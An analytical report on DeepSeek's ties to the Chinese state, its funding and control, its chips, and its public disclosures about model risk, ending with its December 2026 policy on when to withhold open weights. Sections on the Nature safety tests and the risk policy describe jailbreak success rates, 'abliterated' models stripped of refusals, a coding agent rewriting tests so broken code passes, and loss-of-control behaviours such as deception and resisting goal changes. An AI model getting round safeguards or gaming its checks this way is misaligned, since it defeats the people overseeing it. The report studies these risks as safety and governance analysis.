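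DeepSeek was not always at the province's disposal, either. On 13 February 2025 Zhejiang's party secretary, Wang Hao, held a technology symposium with local firms including Alibaba Cloud and Unitree, but DeepSeek was not on the list. In *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025), analysts at the consultancy Trivium China reasonably guessed that the company had probably declined, because they could not imagine that officials had failed to invite it.

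National controls on foreign money came later. In late April 2026, according to The Next Web, the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies told leading AI firms to refuse American capital in coming funding rounds unless they had prior clearance. The Next Web names Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance but not DeepSeek, which was raising money at the time and almost certainly knew of the instruction. The instruction came after Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the deal and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while it investigated.

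### The funding rounds of 2026 and who controls the company

In November 2026 the registration of 31 new partners revealed the structure of the second round, which had raised nearly $16 billion. The partners own parts of a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds the 17.3 percent stake, rather than shares in DeepSeek itself. In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply money and share in the gains, while a general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote the shares. Chengyan's general partner is a small consultancy, Hangzhou Chengce, and Liang owns 99 percent of it. Chengce kept its authority when the outsiders joined, although 郑 reports that its own share of the partnership fell from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent.

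*DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that the partnership for the first round has the same general partner. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026) estimates Liang's direct and indirect holding at 67.42 percent. Chinese law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, so Liang could probably change them alone, even without the votes that Chengce casts for the investors.

The figure of 27 percent for the state's share of the second round came from a leak, but the register allows a rough check. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists each partner's contribution:

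| Partner | Share of the second-round partnership |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.57% |
| CATL (three funds) | 9.57% |
| China Mobile | 7.65% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% |
| Monolith, a private investment firm | 7.17% |
| A fund linked to China Life | 4.78% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% |
| Two vehicles of the state investment bank CICC | 1.91% |

The state-linked partners' shares in this table add up to about 25 percent. A fund associated with the chipmaker SMIC put in another 1.6 percent, which brings the total close to the leaked number. The check covers only the first layer of ownership. 杨 explains that some industrial investors had to join a fund run by an investment firm, and that fund then joined the partnership, so there could be more state money behind such funds.

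The national AI fund is the only state shareholder with a vote. At the valuations reported for the first round, between 330 and 400 billion yuan, its investment bought at most 0.3 percent of DeepSeek.

杨's account of the negotiations also suggests that DeepSeek chose its own shareholders rather than accepting whichever ones officials sent. The company vetted the investors itself and turned down one backer that several investment firms had wanted to bring along. When others asked for better terms, it almost always refused to discuss them. Participants received little information about the company. At least one state-owned funder stayed out because its own rules barred it from such a structure. These details come from unnamed people close to the deal, but they are consistent with what the register shows about control.

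Nobody has reported whether Zhejiang's screening of investors from 2025 was still in force during either round. If it was, the province and the company were both filtering investors, and outsiders could not tell their effects apart.

A stock-market listing may give the state more say than these stakes do. 刘 mentions market reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, with a prospectus due at the end of 2026 and trading in 2027, and 郑 cites confirmation from a person with knowledge of the plan. CITIC Securities would then be both shareholder and adviser. A listing needs approval from the exchange and the securities regulator, and a prospectus must describe the business's risks. This would be one of the few times the Chinese state required DeepSeek to publish something about risk, although the prospectus would be written for investors.

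### Huawei's chips

DeepSeek built its early models on Nvidia hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, half of them H20s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within American export rules.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors after it released R1. DeepSeek had repeated technical problems training a new model on the Ascend chips, so it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference, the less demanding work of running a finished model.

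The sources' word "encouraged" seems accurate, because DeepSeek tried what the officials wanted, found that it didn't work well enough and used something else, with no reported penalty. American policy pushed DeepSeek in the same direction as Beijing's, because a lab that can't count on buying Nvidia's best chips needs another supplier whatever its government thinks.

Dependence on Huawei could still make DeepSeek cautious about what it publishes in the future. If Chinese chips are scarce and officials influence who gets them, a lab has a strong reason to stay on good terms with those officials. There are no reports of anyone using access to chips as leverage against DeepSeek.

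### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

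On this reading, the rules would have little effect on DeepSeek's existing models. Foreigners could keep using its hosted service, and the rules would not cover the weights it has already published. A new model's weights, however, are not public until release, so the exemption may not cover the release itself. Simplified licensing is presumably meant for this gap, but it would still require a licence. If the final version treats offering weights for download as an export, DeepSeek would for the first time need official approval to release each new set of weights.

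The final list had not taken effect by early December. ChinaTalk explained that, in the meantime, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

DeepSeek may be preparing for something of the kind. On 24 November it added the import and export of technology to its registered lines of business, along with telecommunications services and the import and export of goods, according to company register entries reported in IT之家's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026). The register gives no reasons, and a company about to go public might make these changes simply to have its paperwork in order.

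### American allegations of military and intelligence ties

The American government and Congress describe a much closer relationship between DeepSeek and the Chinese state. They are interested parties, since they regard China as a rival and were considering restrictions on DeepSeek when they made most of these accusations.

In February 2025, researchers at the security firm Feroot found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connected it to China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune (2025), DeepSeek's privacy policy already acknowledged storing data on servers in China, so only the link to China Mobile was new. The US government, which has placed limited sanctions on China Mobile, says the company has close ties to the Chinese military. Neither DeepSeek nor China Mobile answered the Associated Press's questions.

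In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China built on this finding and called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security. It alleged that the app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a military-linked company, but acknowledged that the extent of the transmission was unconfirmed. It also said that DeepSeek had very probably copied American models by training on their output, a claim based partly on statements from OpenAI, a competitor.

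The committee's other evidence of state ties is circumstantial. It noted that one of Liang's university teachers had done research on drone swarms, but a teacher's research isn't evidence of whom a former student works for. It also noted that DeepSeek is based in a subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, which Brazil (2025), in *DeepSeek’s Background Raises Multiple Concerns*, describes as an attempt to create a Chinese Silicon Valley, but many companies are based in places like that.

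The most direct accusation came in June 2025, when an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. DeepSeek did not respond to this accusation either. The official's evidence included military procurement records that mention DeepSeek. Such records are ambiguous evidence of willing support, because DeepSeek's model weights are open and an army can download them as easily as a city government can.

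China has replied in general terms. In February 2025, before the committee's report, the government said that it had never required companies to collect or store data, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Tackles Evolving Info Security Concerns*. In its first official statement during that controversy, DeepSeek warned about false information and fake accounts. On the separate charge of smuggled chips, DeepSeek claims that it did not train on illegally imported processors, according to Brazil.

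China Mobile now owns about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek, with no voting rights, through its share of the partnership. This financial tie to a state-owned firm strengthens one part of the American case, though not in the way the committee meant, because it doesn't show whether user data went to China Mobile in 2025.

### Know-how and bad news

The reported controls restrict where certain employees can travel, who can invest in the company and, if the draft becomes law, which technology can leave the country. None of the reports mentions a rule about what DeepSeek may publish on the risks of its models. Such an order might never become public, so the lack of press coverage is only weak evidence that none exists. DeepSeek's behaviour is better evidence, because after High-Flyer began holding the passports in early 2025, the company kept releasing weights for anyone to download, from R1-0528 that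 May to V4 the next year.

The open release of DeepSeek's models counts against one part of the secrecy view. If officials feared leaks enough to stop DeepSeek from describing dangerous abilities, they should have worried more about letting it release the models themselves, which foreign laboratories can download and test for those abilities. Releasing the weights gives up most of what silence about their risks could protect. Exceptions include a method for getting round a model's safeguards and tests on a model that DeepSeek has not yet released.

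The argument from prestige still holds, because a state can allow a company to release its models' weights and still be embarrassed by a frank account of what the models can do. The American allegations give DeepSeek a similar reason for caution, even without pressure from Beijing, because a candid report on what its models can do in a cyberattack would be quoted in Washington within days.

Of the controls on staff, the rules on secrets are the most likely to restrict publication too. No outsider has seen a definition of what counts as a secret at DeepSeek. If it covers safety test results, a researcher could break the law by publishing them or discussing them with a foreign colleague. The travel limits already make such conversations rarer, and they may discourage staff from raising concerns.

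## What DeepSeek has told the public about the risks of its models

People usually call DeepSeek open because it releases its models' weights and publishes long papers about how it trained them. Judging the risk of misuse also requires knowing how the models behave when people try to do harm with them. DeepSeek published almost nothing about that when it released R1 in January 2025. It published substantial test results that September, seven months after Liang attended the Xi meeting, but they cover harmful chat answers and hardly address systemic risk.

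Most of the evidence in this section comes from DeepSeek's own documents, so it is much stronger than the evidence about passports and investors. The exception is a risk evaluation that the company reportedly carried out but did not publish.

### The promises of December 2024

DeepSeek promised to be open about risk before R1 made it famous, when it became one of the 17 companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the domestic counterpart of the Seoul commitments. It apparently appears in the English list of signatories under a literal translation of its Chinese name, "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd." *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) also counts DeepSeek among the signatories.

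The signatories promised to:

- appoint someone responsible for safety, set up a team to assess risks, and choose their own "risk baselines";
- have specialists attack each model before releasing or updating it;
- protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks;
- test the security of the computers that run their models;
- tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries;
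- study the risks of new uses such as agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements", and share what they find.

The Chinese text sets no deadlines or penalties. Singer points out that it also lacks red lines, the risk thresholds at the centre of the Seoul commitments. He suggests that red lines would have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The text does ask for safety measures when a company releases an open-source model, which matters a great deal for DeepSeek.

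These promises carried some official weight. CAICT, the think tank that announced them, belongs to the industry ministry, and an earlier pledge from the same alliance had contributed to China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. DeepSeek later disclosed more about risk, as it had agreed to do when it was still a fairly obscure company and Liang had not yet met the premier or the president.

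CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the successor to the 2024 text, came out in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It adds promises to cooperate internationally and to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. It drops the phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents, which was the closest the 2024 text came to mentioning loss of control.

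AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round. The absence is weak evidence that DeepSeek was backing away, because the published framework has no list of company signatories that would show its competitors signed and it refused. Research institutions led by CAICT issued the framework. A critic of the article replied that companies had not yet been able to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just described how they were carrying out the 2024 promises.

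### Safety in the original R1 paper

DeepSeek published its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with the model, about a month after signing the commitments. The paper describes the methods in detail, including each stage of training, how the model earned rewards, and two approaches that DeepSeek tried and abandoned.

The original paper has a few sentences on safety but no section on it. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek rewarded the model for being helpful and harmless. To judge harmlessness, it checked the intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. The paper reports results on about twenty benchmarks, none of which tests safety.

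The only figure in the R1 paper that bears on safety is a drop in accuracy. On a Chinese test of short factual questions, R1 scored 63.7 percent, below the older V3's 68.0 percent. DeepSeek said this was because R1 tended to refuse certain questions after safety training, and that it could have scored over 70 percent without that training. The paper doesn't describe the questions R1 refused. Refusing factual questions in Chinese looks more like content control than protection against weapons or hacking, but that is a guess.

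A person who downloaded R1 in January 2025 could learn from its paper how well the model did in mathematics competitions, but not how often it would help with a crime. This is a very low baseline for judging what came later.

### The note to users

At the start of September 2025, DeepSeek posted a document explaining how its models work and what data it trains them on. Chow noted in the South China Morning Post report *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the document appeared while Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry.

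The note is for ordinary users. DeepSeek says that the data for the main stage of training come mostly from public web pages and licensed sources, and that it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence and spam. A small part of the data for later training may come from what users type, after DeepSeek removes identifying details, and users can opt out.

DeepSeek then describes two sources of risk. The first is that the technology is immature. Models "hallucinate", meaning they produce plausible but false statements, and the company says it cannot guarantee that its own won't. It advises people not to treat answers on medicine, law or money as professional advice.

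The other source of risk is misuse, under which DeepSeek lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It adds that technology is neutral and that the risks come from how people apply it. The list does not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

DeepSeek also states that it has an internal system for managing risk, assesses the safety of its models and has testers attack them. These are close to the practices it promised in December 2024, and the note arguably meets the promise to tell the public about risks. But the note names no tests and gives no results, so readers have only the company's word that the testing takes place.

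### The unpublished evaluation

Also in September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported on a private risk evaluation, citing unnamed sources. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. According to Chang and Hsiao, neither the scope nor the timing of the evaluation is public.

They describe it as an evaluation of "frontier" risks and as an assessment of dangers to public safety and social stability. The second description could cover a model that helps someone attack a power grid or one that spreads rumours. Without the document, we cannot tell how much of the evaluation concerned systemic risk.

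The evaluation plausibly exists, since DeepSeek says it assesses and red-teams its models, but the claim rests on one newspaper's anonymous sources. If it is true, DeepSeek's public silence on systemic risk in 2025 was partly a decision not to publish, not just a small lab's failure to look for such risk. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the secrecy view in DeepSeek's disclosures, although it doesn't show who made the decision.

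### The safety tests in Nature

On 17 September 2025 Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), with Liang as a co-author. This version has a short statement on ethics and safety and a long supplement with test results, neither of which was in the January version.

In the statement, Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, can lead R1 to produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives. They add that R1's better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that anyone can weaken the safeguards of a public model by training it further. They rate the model's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior when combined with DeepSeek's "risk control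 system".

#### How the filter works

The risk control system is a guardrail on DeepSeek's servers. After each turn of a conversation, it compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to V3 with a numbered set of safety standards, and V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them. The service can then withdraw the answer.

These standards, printed in the supplement, combine content control with protection against misuse. Some forbid help with weapons, drugs, hacking or terrorism. Others forbid predicting an earthquake or a stock-market crash within the next six months, "denying existing regulations", and teaching people how to get round network restrictions. A falling rate of "unsafe" answers can therefore reflect either content control or protection against misuse.

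#### Tests on DeepSeek's own questions

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. The 28 kinds fall into four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harm to people, and breaches of ethics. A later version of GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. In a sample that people also checked, their labels matched GPT-4o's more than 95 percent of the time.

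For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 templates for tricking a model and combined them at random with the same questions. The table shows the results for DeepSeek's models with and without the filter.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
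| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to six out of seven jailbreak attempts, more than twice the rate of any other model in the comparison. V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, did far better. With the filter on, R1 was among the safest models, mainly because the system refused almost everything.

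The main text's comparison with GPT-4o is accurate for plain questions, where the two models are only three percentage points apart, but under jailbreaks R1's rate of unsafe responses is nearly three times as high. Someone who reads only the ethics statement will therefore think the downloaded model is safer than the supplement shows.

The supplement's commentary has a similar problem. It praises R1 for handling questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well. That is reasonable with the filter on, when 6.6 percent of R1's answers to such questions were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9 percent were unsafe, the highest share of any model tested.

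In these comparisons, R1 without its filter may have been compared with competitors that had some outside protection, since the supplement presumes that o1's many refusals come from a filter at OpenAI. This matters when judging which company trained the safer model, but not to someone running R1 at home. The supplement advises developers who build services on open models to add a filter like DeepSeek's.

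#### Public benchmarks and other languages

DeepSeek also reported scores on six public safety benchmarks, which cover topics such as dangerous instructions, social bias and excessive refusal. R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 with the filter, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6) and o1 (93.6). Without the filter it averaged 85.9, lower than every competitor.

All of that drop comes from HarmBench, the only one of the six for which the supplement gives separate scores with and without the filter. R1's score there fell from 89.3 to 35.0. DeepSeek explains this by saying that R1 failed on questions about intellectual property, for instance by writing out the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song on request. Reproducing lyrics is much less dangerous than explaining how to make a bomb, but the supplement doesn't break the score down, so readers can't check how much of the drop comes from copyright questions.

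Another test used 9,330 questions in 50 languages. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 got 85.9 percent of the possible points with the filter and 74.2 percent without it, compared with 88.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75.2 percent for GPT-4o. R1 did not do dramatically worse in any one language than in the rest.

#### What the tests add to the record

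All of these tests measure whether a model gives an answer that a judge considers unsafe, but not how much the answer would help someone who meant to use it. Testers could measure that by checking whether novices get further in planning an attack with the model than without it, or by letting the model try to break into a practice network. The supplement has questions about cybercrime and dangerous materials, but no experiment of this sort and nothing on loss of control. The warning that R1's reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable isn't based on any measurement.

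DeepSeek also published the results late. It copied most of the public benchmark scores from an independent website in April 2025, three months after releasing the weights, and published them in September. By then R1-0528 had replaced the model they describe.

Even so, Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* called this a significant shift toward transparency, which seems fair compared with January. A revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* also describes the safety training that the original barely mentioned, including 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Security Boulevard adds that the Nature paper put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, a figure that excludes the base model.

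DeepSeek reported in one of the world's best-known journals that the version of its most famous model that anyone can download fails most of the time under attack. According to Security Boulevard, people on Chinese social media celebrated DeepSeek as the first language-model company to pass peer review. Scientific prestige apparently outweighed the embarrassment, at least for risks of this kind, which counts against the argument that a celebrated company must hide bad news to protect national prestige.

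Peer review may also explain part of the change. A journal's referees can ask for safety tests before they recommend publication, whereas a company that posts its own paper decides what goes into it.

### After the Nature paper

DeepSeek did not make such tests a regular part of its releases. The technical report for V3.2, from December 2025, again covers the model's design, training and benchmark scores. The limitations it lists are gaps in general knowledge, long-winded reasoning and weaker results on the hardest tasks. It includes no safety tests like those published in Nature, and the model card mostly explains how to run the model. Since V3.2 was a model for agents, the safety results for R1's chat answers were a poor guide to its risks.

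The 15 October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, by Wagner and Lindblad, covers how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test so that a broken program passes it.

DeepSeek had already written about reward hacking in the original *DeepSeek-R1* paper, where it gave the problem as a reason for abandoning one of its training methods. In that setting, reward hacking was an engineering problem that made models worse at reasoning. In an agent that acts on its own, the same tendency is closer to loss of control, because the agent is pursuing something other than what people asked for. DeepSeek's first general statement on systemic risk, the risk policy, followed in December.

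### Weights, methods and risk findings

The table separates three kinds of openness: publishing the model itself, explaining how DeepSeek made it, and reporting what could go wrong with it.

| Date | Weights | Methods | Risk findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | V3 and R1 published, R1 under a freer licence | Detailed papers, including failed attempts | A promise to disclose risks; one remark on refusals in the R1 paper |
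| May 2025 | R1-0528 published | No major change | No major change |
| September 2025 | No major change | Training data described in general terms; details of safety training | Hallucination and misuse described; test results for R1 and V3; frontier evaluation reportedly withheld |
| December 2025 | V3.2 published | Technical report | No safety tests in the report |
| April to November 2026 | V4 published | Technical report | Reward hacking in agents, by October |

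DeepSeek has been open about its weights and methods from the start, but its openness about risk rose sharply in September 2025 and then fell back with V3.2. It reported that R1 would give unsafe answers, a familiar weakness with a known remedy. Through November 2026, however, there is little sign that it reported what its models could contribute to a serious attack.

### How outsiders score its transparency

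DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025. The index measures how much a developer discloses about its data, computing power, models and their effects, not whether the models are safe.

The marking in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* is strict. DeepSeek earned four points on the first 15 items, which all concern training data. Two were for explaining the source and purpose of its synthetic data (training text written by other models). The other two were for describing how and why it filters its data, in wording that matches the September note. DeepSeek got nothing for naming its data sources, because it did so only in general terms, and nothing on the name of its web crawler or the pay of the people who label data.

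The September disclosures therefore improved DeepSeek's score slightly, but didn't put it among the four developers that the index credits with testing for risks before release and reporting the results. That is consistent with the timing of the published comparisons for R1, which came after its release.

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent reviewers instead grade companies on how well they manage the dangers of their technology. The contents of the institute's *2025年冬季全球AI安全指数报告* (2025), a Chinese posting of the winter edition, list the areas they consider, among them risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival), and governance and accountability. DeepSeek's failing grade in the Summer 2026 edition came after the V4 preview, so whatever DeepSeek disclosed with that model did not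 satisfy the reviewers.

The institute also sends companies a questionnaire where they can describe practices they haven't published. DeepSeek did not answer the one for July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Neither did Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, while OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu did. DeepSeek's failure to reply is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies are especially reluctant to talk about risk, but it did lose the company a chance to get credit for any safety work it hasn't published.

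## The risk policy of December 2026

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted the 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" in the transparency centre of its website. It was the company's first public explanation of how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release openly. The policy sets conditions for publishing model weights, under which DeepSeek may have to withhold some. One news site reported that the document was no longer on the website by the next afternoon.

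DeepSeek released the policy quietly. 新浪财经's *DeepSeek发布开源AI风险管控文件* (2026), a wire item from 20:59 that evening, credits internet users with spotting the file. Several Chinese outlets described it within three hours, and the longest account, 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), goes through the text part by part. The press accounts agree on the main provisions, so the policy's content is fairly well established even without an official copy. According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework. The 12 pages are only a summary, and the full version isn't public.

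### What DeepSeek tests for

The policy covers four kinds of systemic risk. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from a news site in Shanghai, and 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), from a Beijing newspaper, explain what each one includes:

- Cyberattacks: whether the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks: whether it makes such weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use.
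- Harmful manipulation: whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway the few whose decisions have very large effects.
- Loss of control: whether it might copy or improve itself, deceive people, resist changes to its goals, seek power, or build other AI systems on its own.

None of these is content control, which DeepSeek's published standards for its filter had mixed with protection against misuse.

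For each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists matching tests for capability, tendency and the effectiveness of safeguards. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek separates capability from tendency because a model that is able but not inclined to deceive people is in a different situation from one that does deceive them.

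That distinction is sound for a hosted service, where DeepSeek decides which version people use. It is less reassuring for open weights, because anyone can download a well-behaved model and train it to behave badly. Once the weights are released, the model's capabilities matter more than its original tendencies.

The evaluators then combine the test results with an account of how harm could occur. 智东西 reports that they must record how severe and how likely the harm would be, how uncertain they are and why, and what the release would contribute to the risk. They must describe both its marginal contribution, which is what the release adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and its cumulative contribution, which includes small additions that build up over successive releases. A tenth model that can write malicious software may add almost nothing on its own, even though attackers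 are much better equipped with ten such models than with none.

DeepSeek also commits to assessing models during training and at major updates, and to monitoring their safety scores continuously. If a score falls short or changes unexpectedly, the company says it will look for the cause and adjust the training data, the training method or its detection tools.

### Separate decisions for weights and the hosted service

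DeepSeek offers its models through its website and programming interface, and also releases them openly. The policy requires a separate assessment and approval for each channel, so a model can be approved for the website and interface without qualifying for open release, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out. The hosted service has guardrails that an open release lacks, and R1 did very badly in the Nature tests without them.

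Before publishing weights, DeepSeek must therefore switch off the service's filters and test the model again in all four areas. 智东西 mentions this only as a condition for the middle of the policy's three tiers, but Guancha, 刘 and TechNode describe it as a rule for every model DeepSeek proposes to release openly. This would be a considerable change from V3.2, whose technical report included no such tests.

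A test without guardrails may still not cover what a determined user would do, because switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and users can remove those too. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that after OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, hundreds of "abliterated" versions appeared, which people had altered to stop them refusing requests. OpenAI had prepared for this by training gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and testing the result. No published account of DeepSeek's policy mentions a similar step. If DeepSeek tests only the unmodified model, it will underestimate what some people can do with the weights.

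The order of testing and release matters because a developer can't recall published weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that DeepSeek should have tested V3.2 even though it was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, because some later model will cross a dangerous threshold and someone has to notice before its release. The article's example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies kept circulating after its removal.

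DeepSeek describes three layers of protection: safety training, guardrails, and measures specific to open weights. The safety training includes checking where data come from and filtering them before the main stage of training. Of the three layers, only safety training is part of the downloaded model. The measures for open weights are publishing a model card, watching for public reports of problems, taking complaints through a contact address, and writing licence terms that cover the four kinds of harm.

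The licence terms are puzzling because DeepSeek is keeping the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews, and this standard software licence doesn't restrict how people use a product. DeepSeek would have to add separate terms of use to cover cyberattacks or weapons, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning either.

### The three tiers

In each risk area, DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and with the world's leading models available only through a controlled service. General rankings don't affect the tier. The table gives the conditions for publishing weights.

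| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; a test without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
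| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; approval by the ethics committee |

The committee, made up mostly of DeepSeek's own staff, must approve the release of weights at both L2 and L3, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek promises only to consider a staged release, in which a developer might give the weights to selected researchers before everyone else.

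A red-line analysis assesses how close the model would come to a level of risk that DeepSeek says it will not accept. Guancha reports that DeepSeek sets these limits with reference to version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which had evaluated a DeepSeek model a week earlier. The framework has five types of red line across the four areas, and defines each by where people use the model, who poses the threat, and what ability the model gives them.

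In an invented example, a red line might be crossed when an amateur (the threat) who has downloaded the weights (the setting) gets enough help to make a working nerve agent (the ability). The evaluators would estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safeguards, and then judge whether it falls short of that line by a comfortable distance, called the safety margin.

Red lines are new for DeepSeek, since the commitments it signed in December 2024 had none. Taking the thresholds from a published framework makes it harder for DeepSeek to change them unnoticed, although the company still decides whether its models cross them.

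### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a model and wants to publish the weights. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100. A higher score means a greater ability to cause harm in that area.

| Risk area | DeepSeek's new model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 84 | 70 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 41 | 55 | 74 | L1 |
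| Harmful manipulation | 52 | 58 | 71 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 57 | 73 | L1 |

The new model scores above even the leading closed model in cyberattacks, which puts it at L3 there, so DeepSeek can't publish its weights unless the red-line analysis of cyberattacks finds a safety margin. The three L1 results don't compensate, because being poor at chemistry doesn't make the model less useful for attacking a hospital's network. A policy based on averages would let it through, since its average of about 57 is lower than the strongest open-weight model's 60 and far below the closed model's 75.

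DeepSeek could still offer this model on its own website if it passed the separate assessment for the hosted service. Customers who want to run a model on their own machines would then have to use an older or weaker one.

凤凰网 reports that if DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability. Suppose it retrains the model without examples of working attack code, and the cyberattack score falls from 84 to 76. The model now scores below the leading closed model but still above the strongest open one, so it moves to L2. DeepSeek can publish it if the red-line analysis is satisfactory, the other L2 conditions are met and the ethics committee agrees.

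### When a rival releases stronger weights

Suppose that, while the committee is deliberating, another company releases an open-weight model that scores 79 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's model still scores 76 and is just as dangerous as before, but it is no longer as strong as the best open-weight model. It therefore drops to L1, where the policy requires neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval.

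A sensible argument for this is that attackers would choose the rival's model, so withholding DeepSeek's would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful tool without making anyone much safer. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss, which it released after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available.

Transformer criticised OpenAI's reasoning for resting on "a moving target", with no outside oversight, and the same objection applies to DeepSeek's tiers. If the rival released its model without testing it, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone else, including companies that would otherwise have done a red-line analysis. The standard for open weights can also only loosen. Since nobody can recall published weights, the strongest open-weight model in any area can be replaced only by a stronger one. A model that DeepSeek holds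 back at L2 may therefore qualify as L1 a few months later without becoming any safer.

A model at L3 can drop to L2 when the developers of the leading closed models release something stronger. A lab that stays slightly behind those developers in all four areas will never reach L3, so the policy's strictest rule may apply to DeepSeek only rarely, or only in an area where its models are unusually strong.

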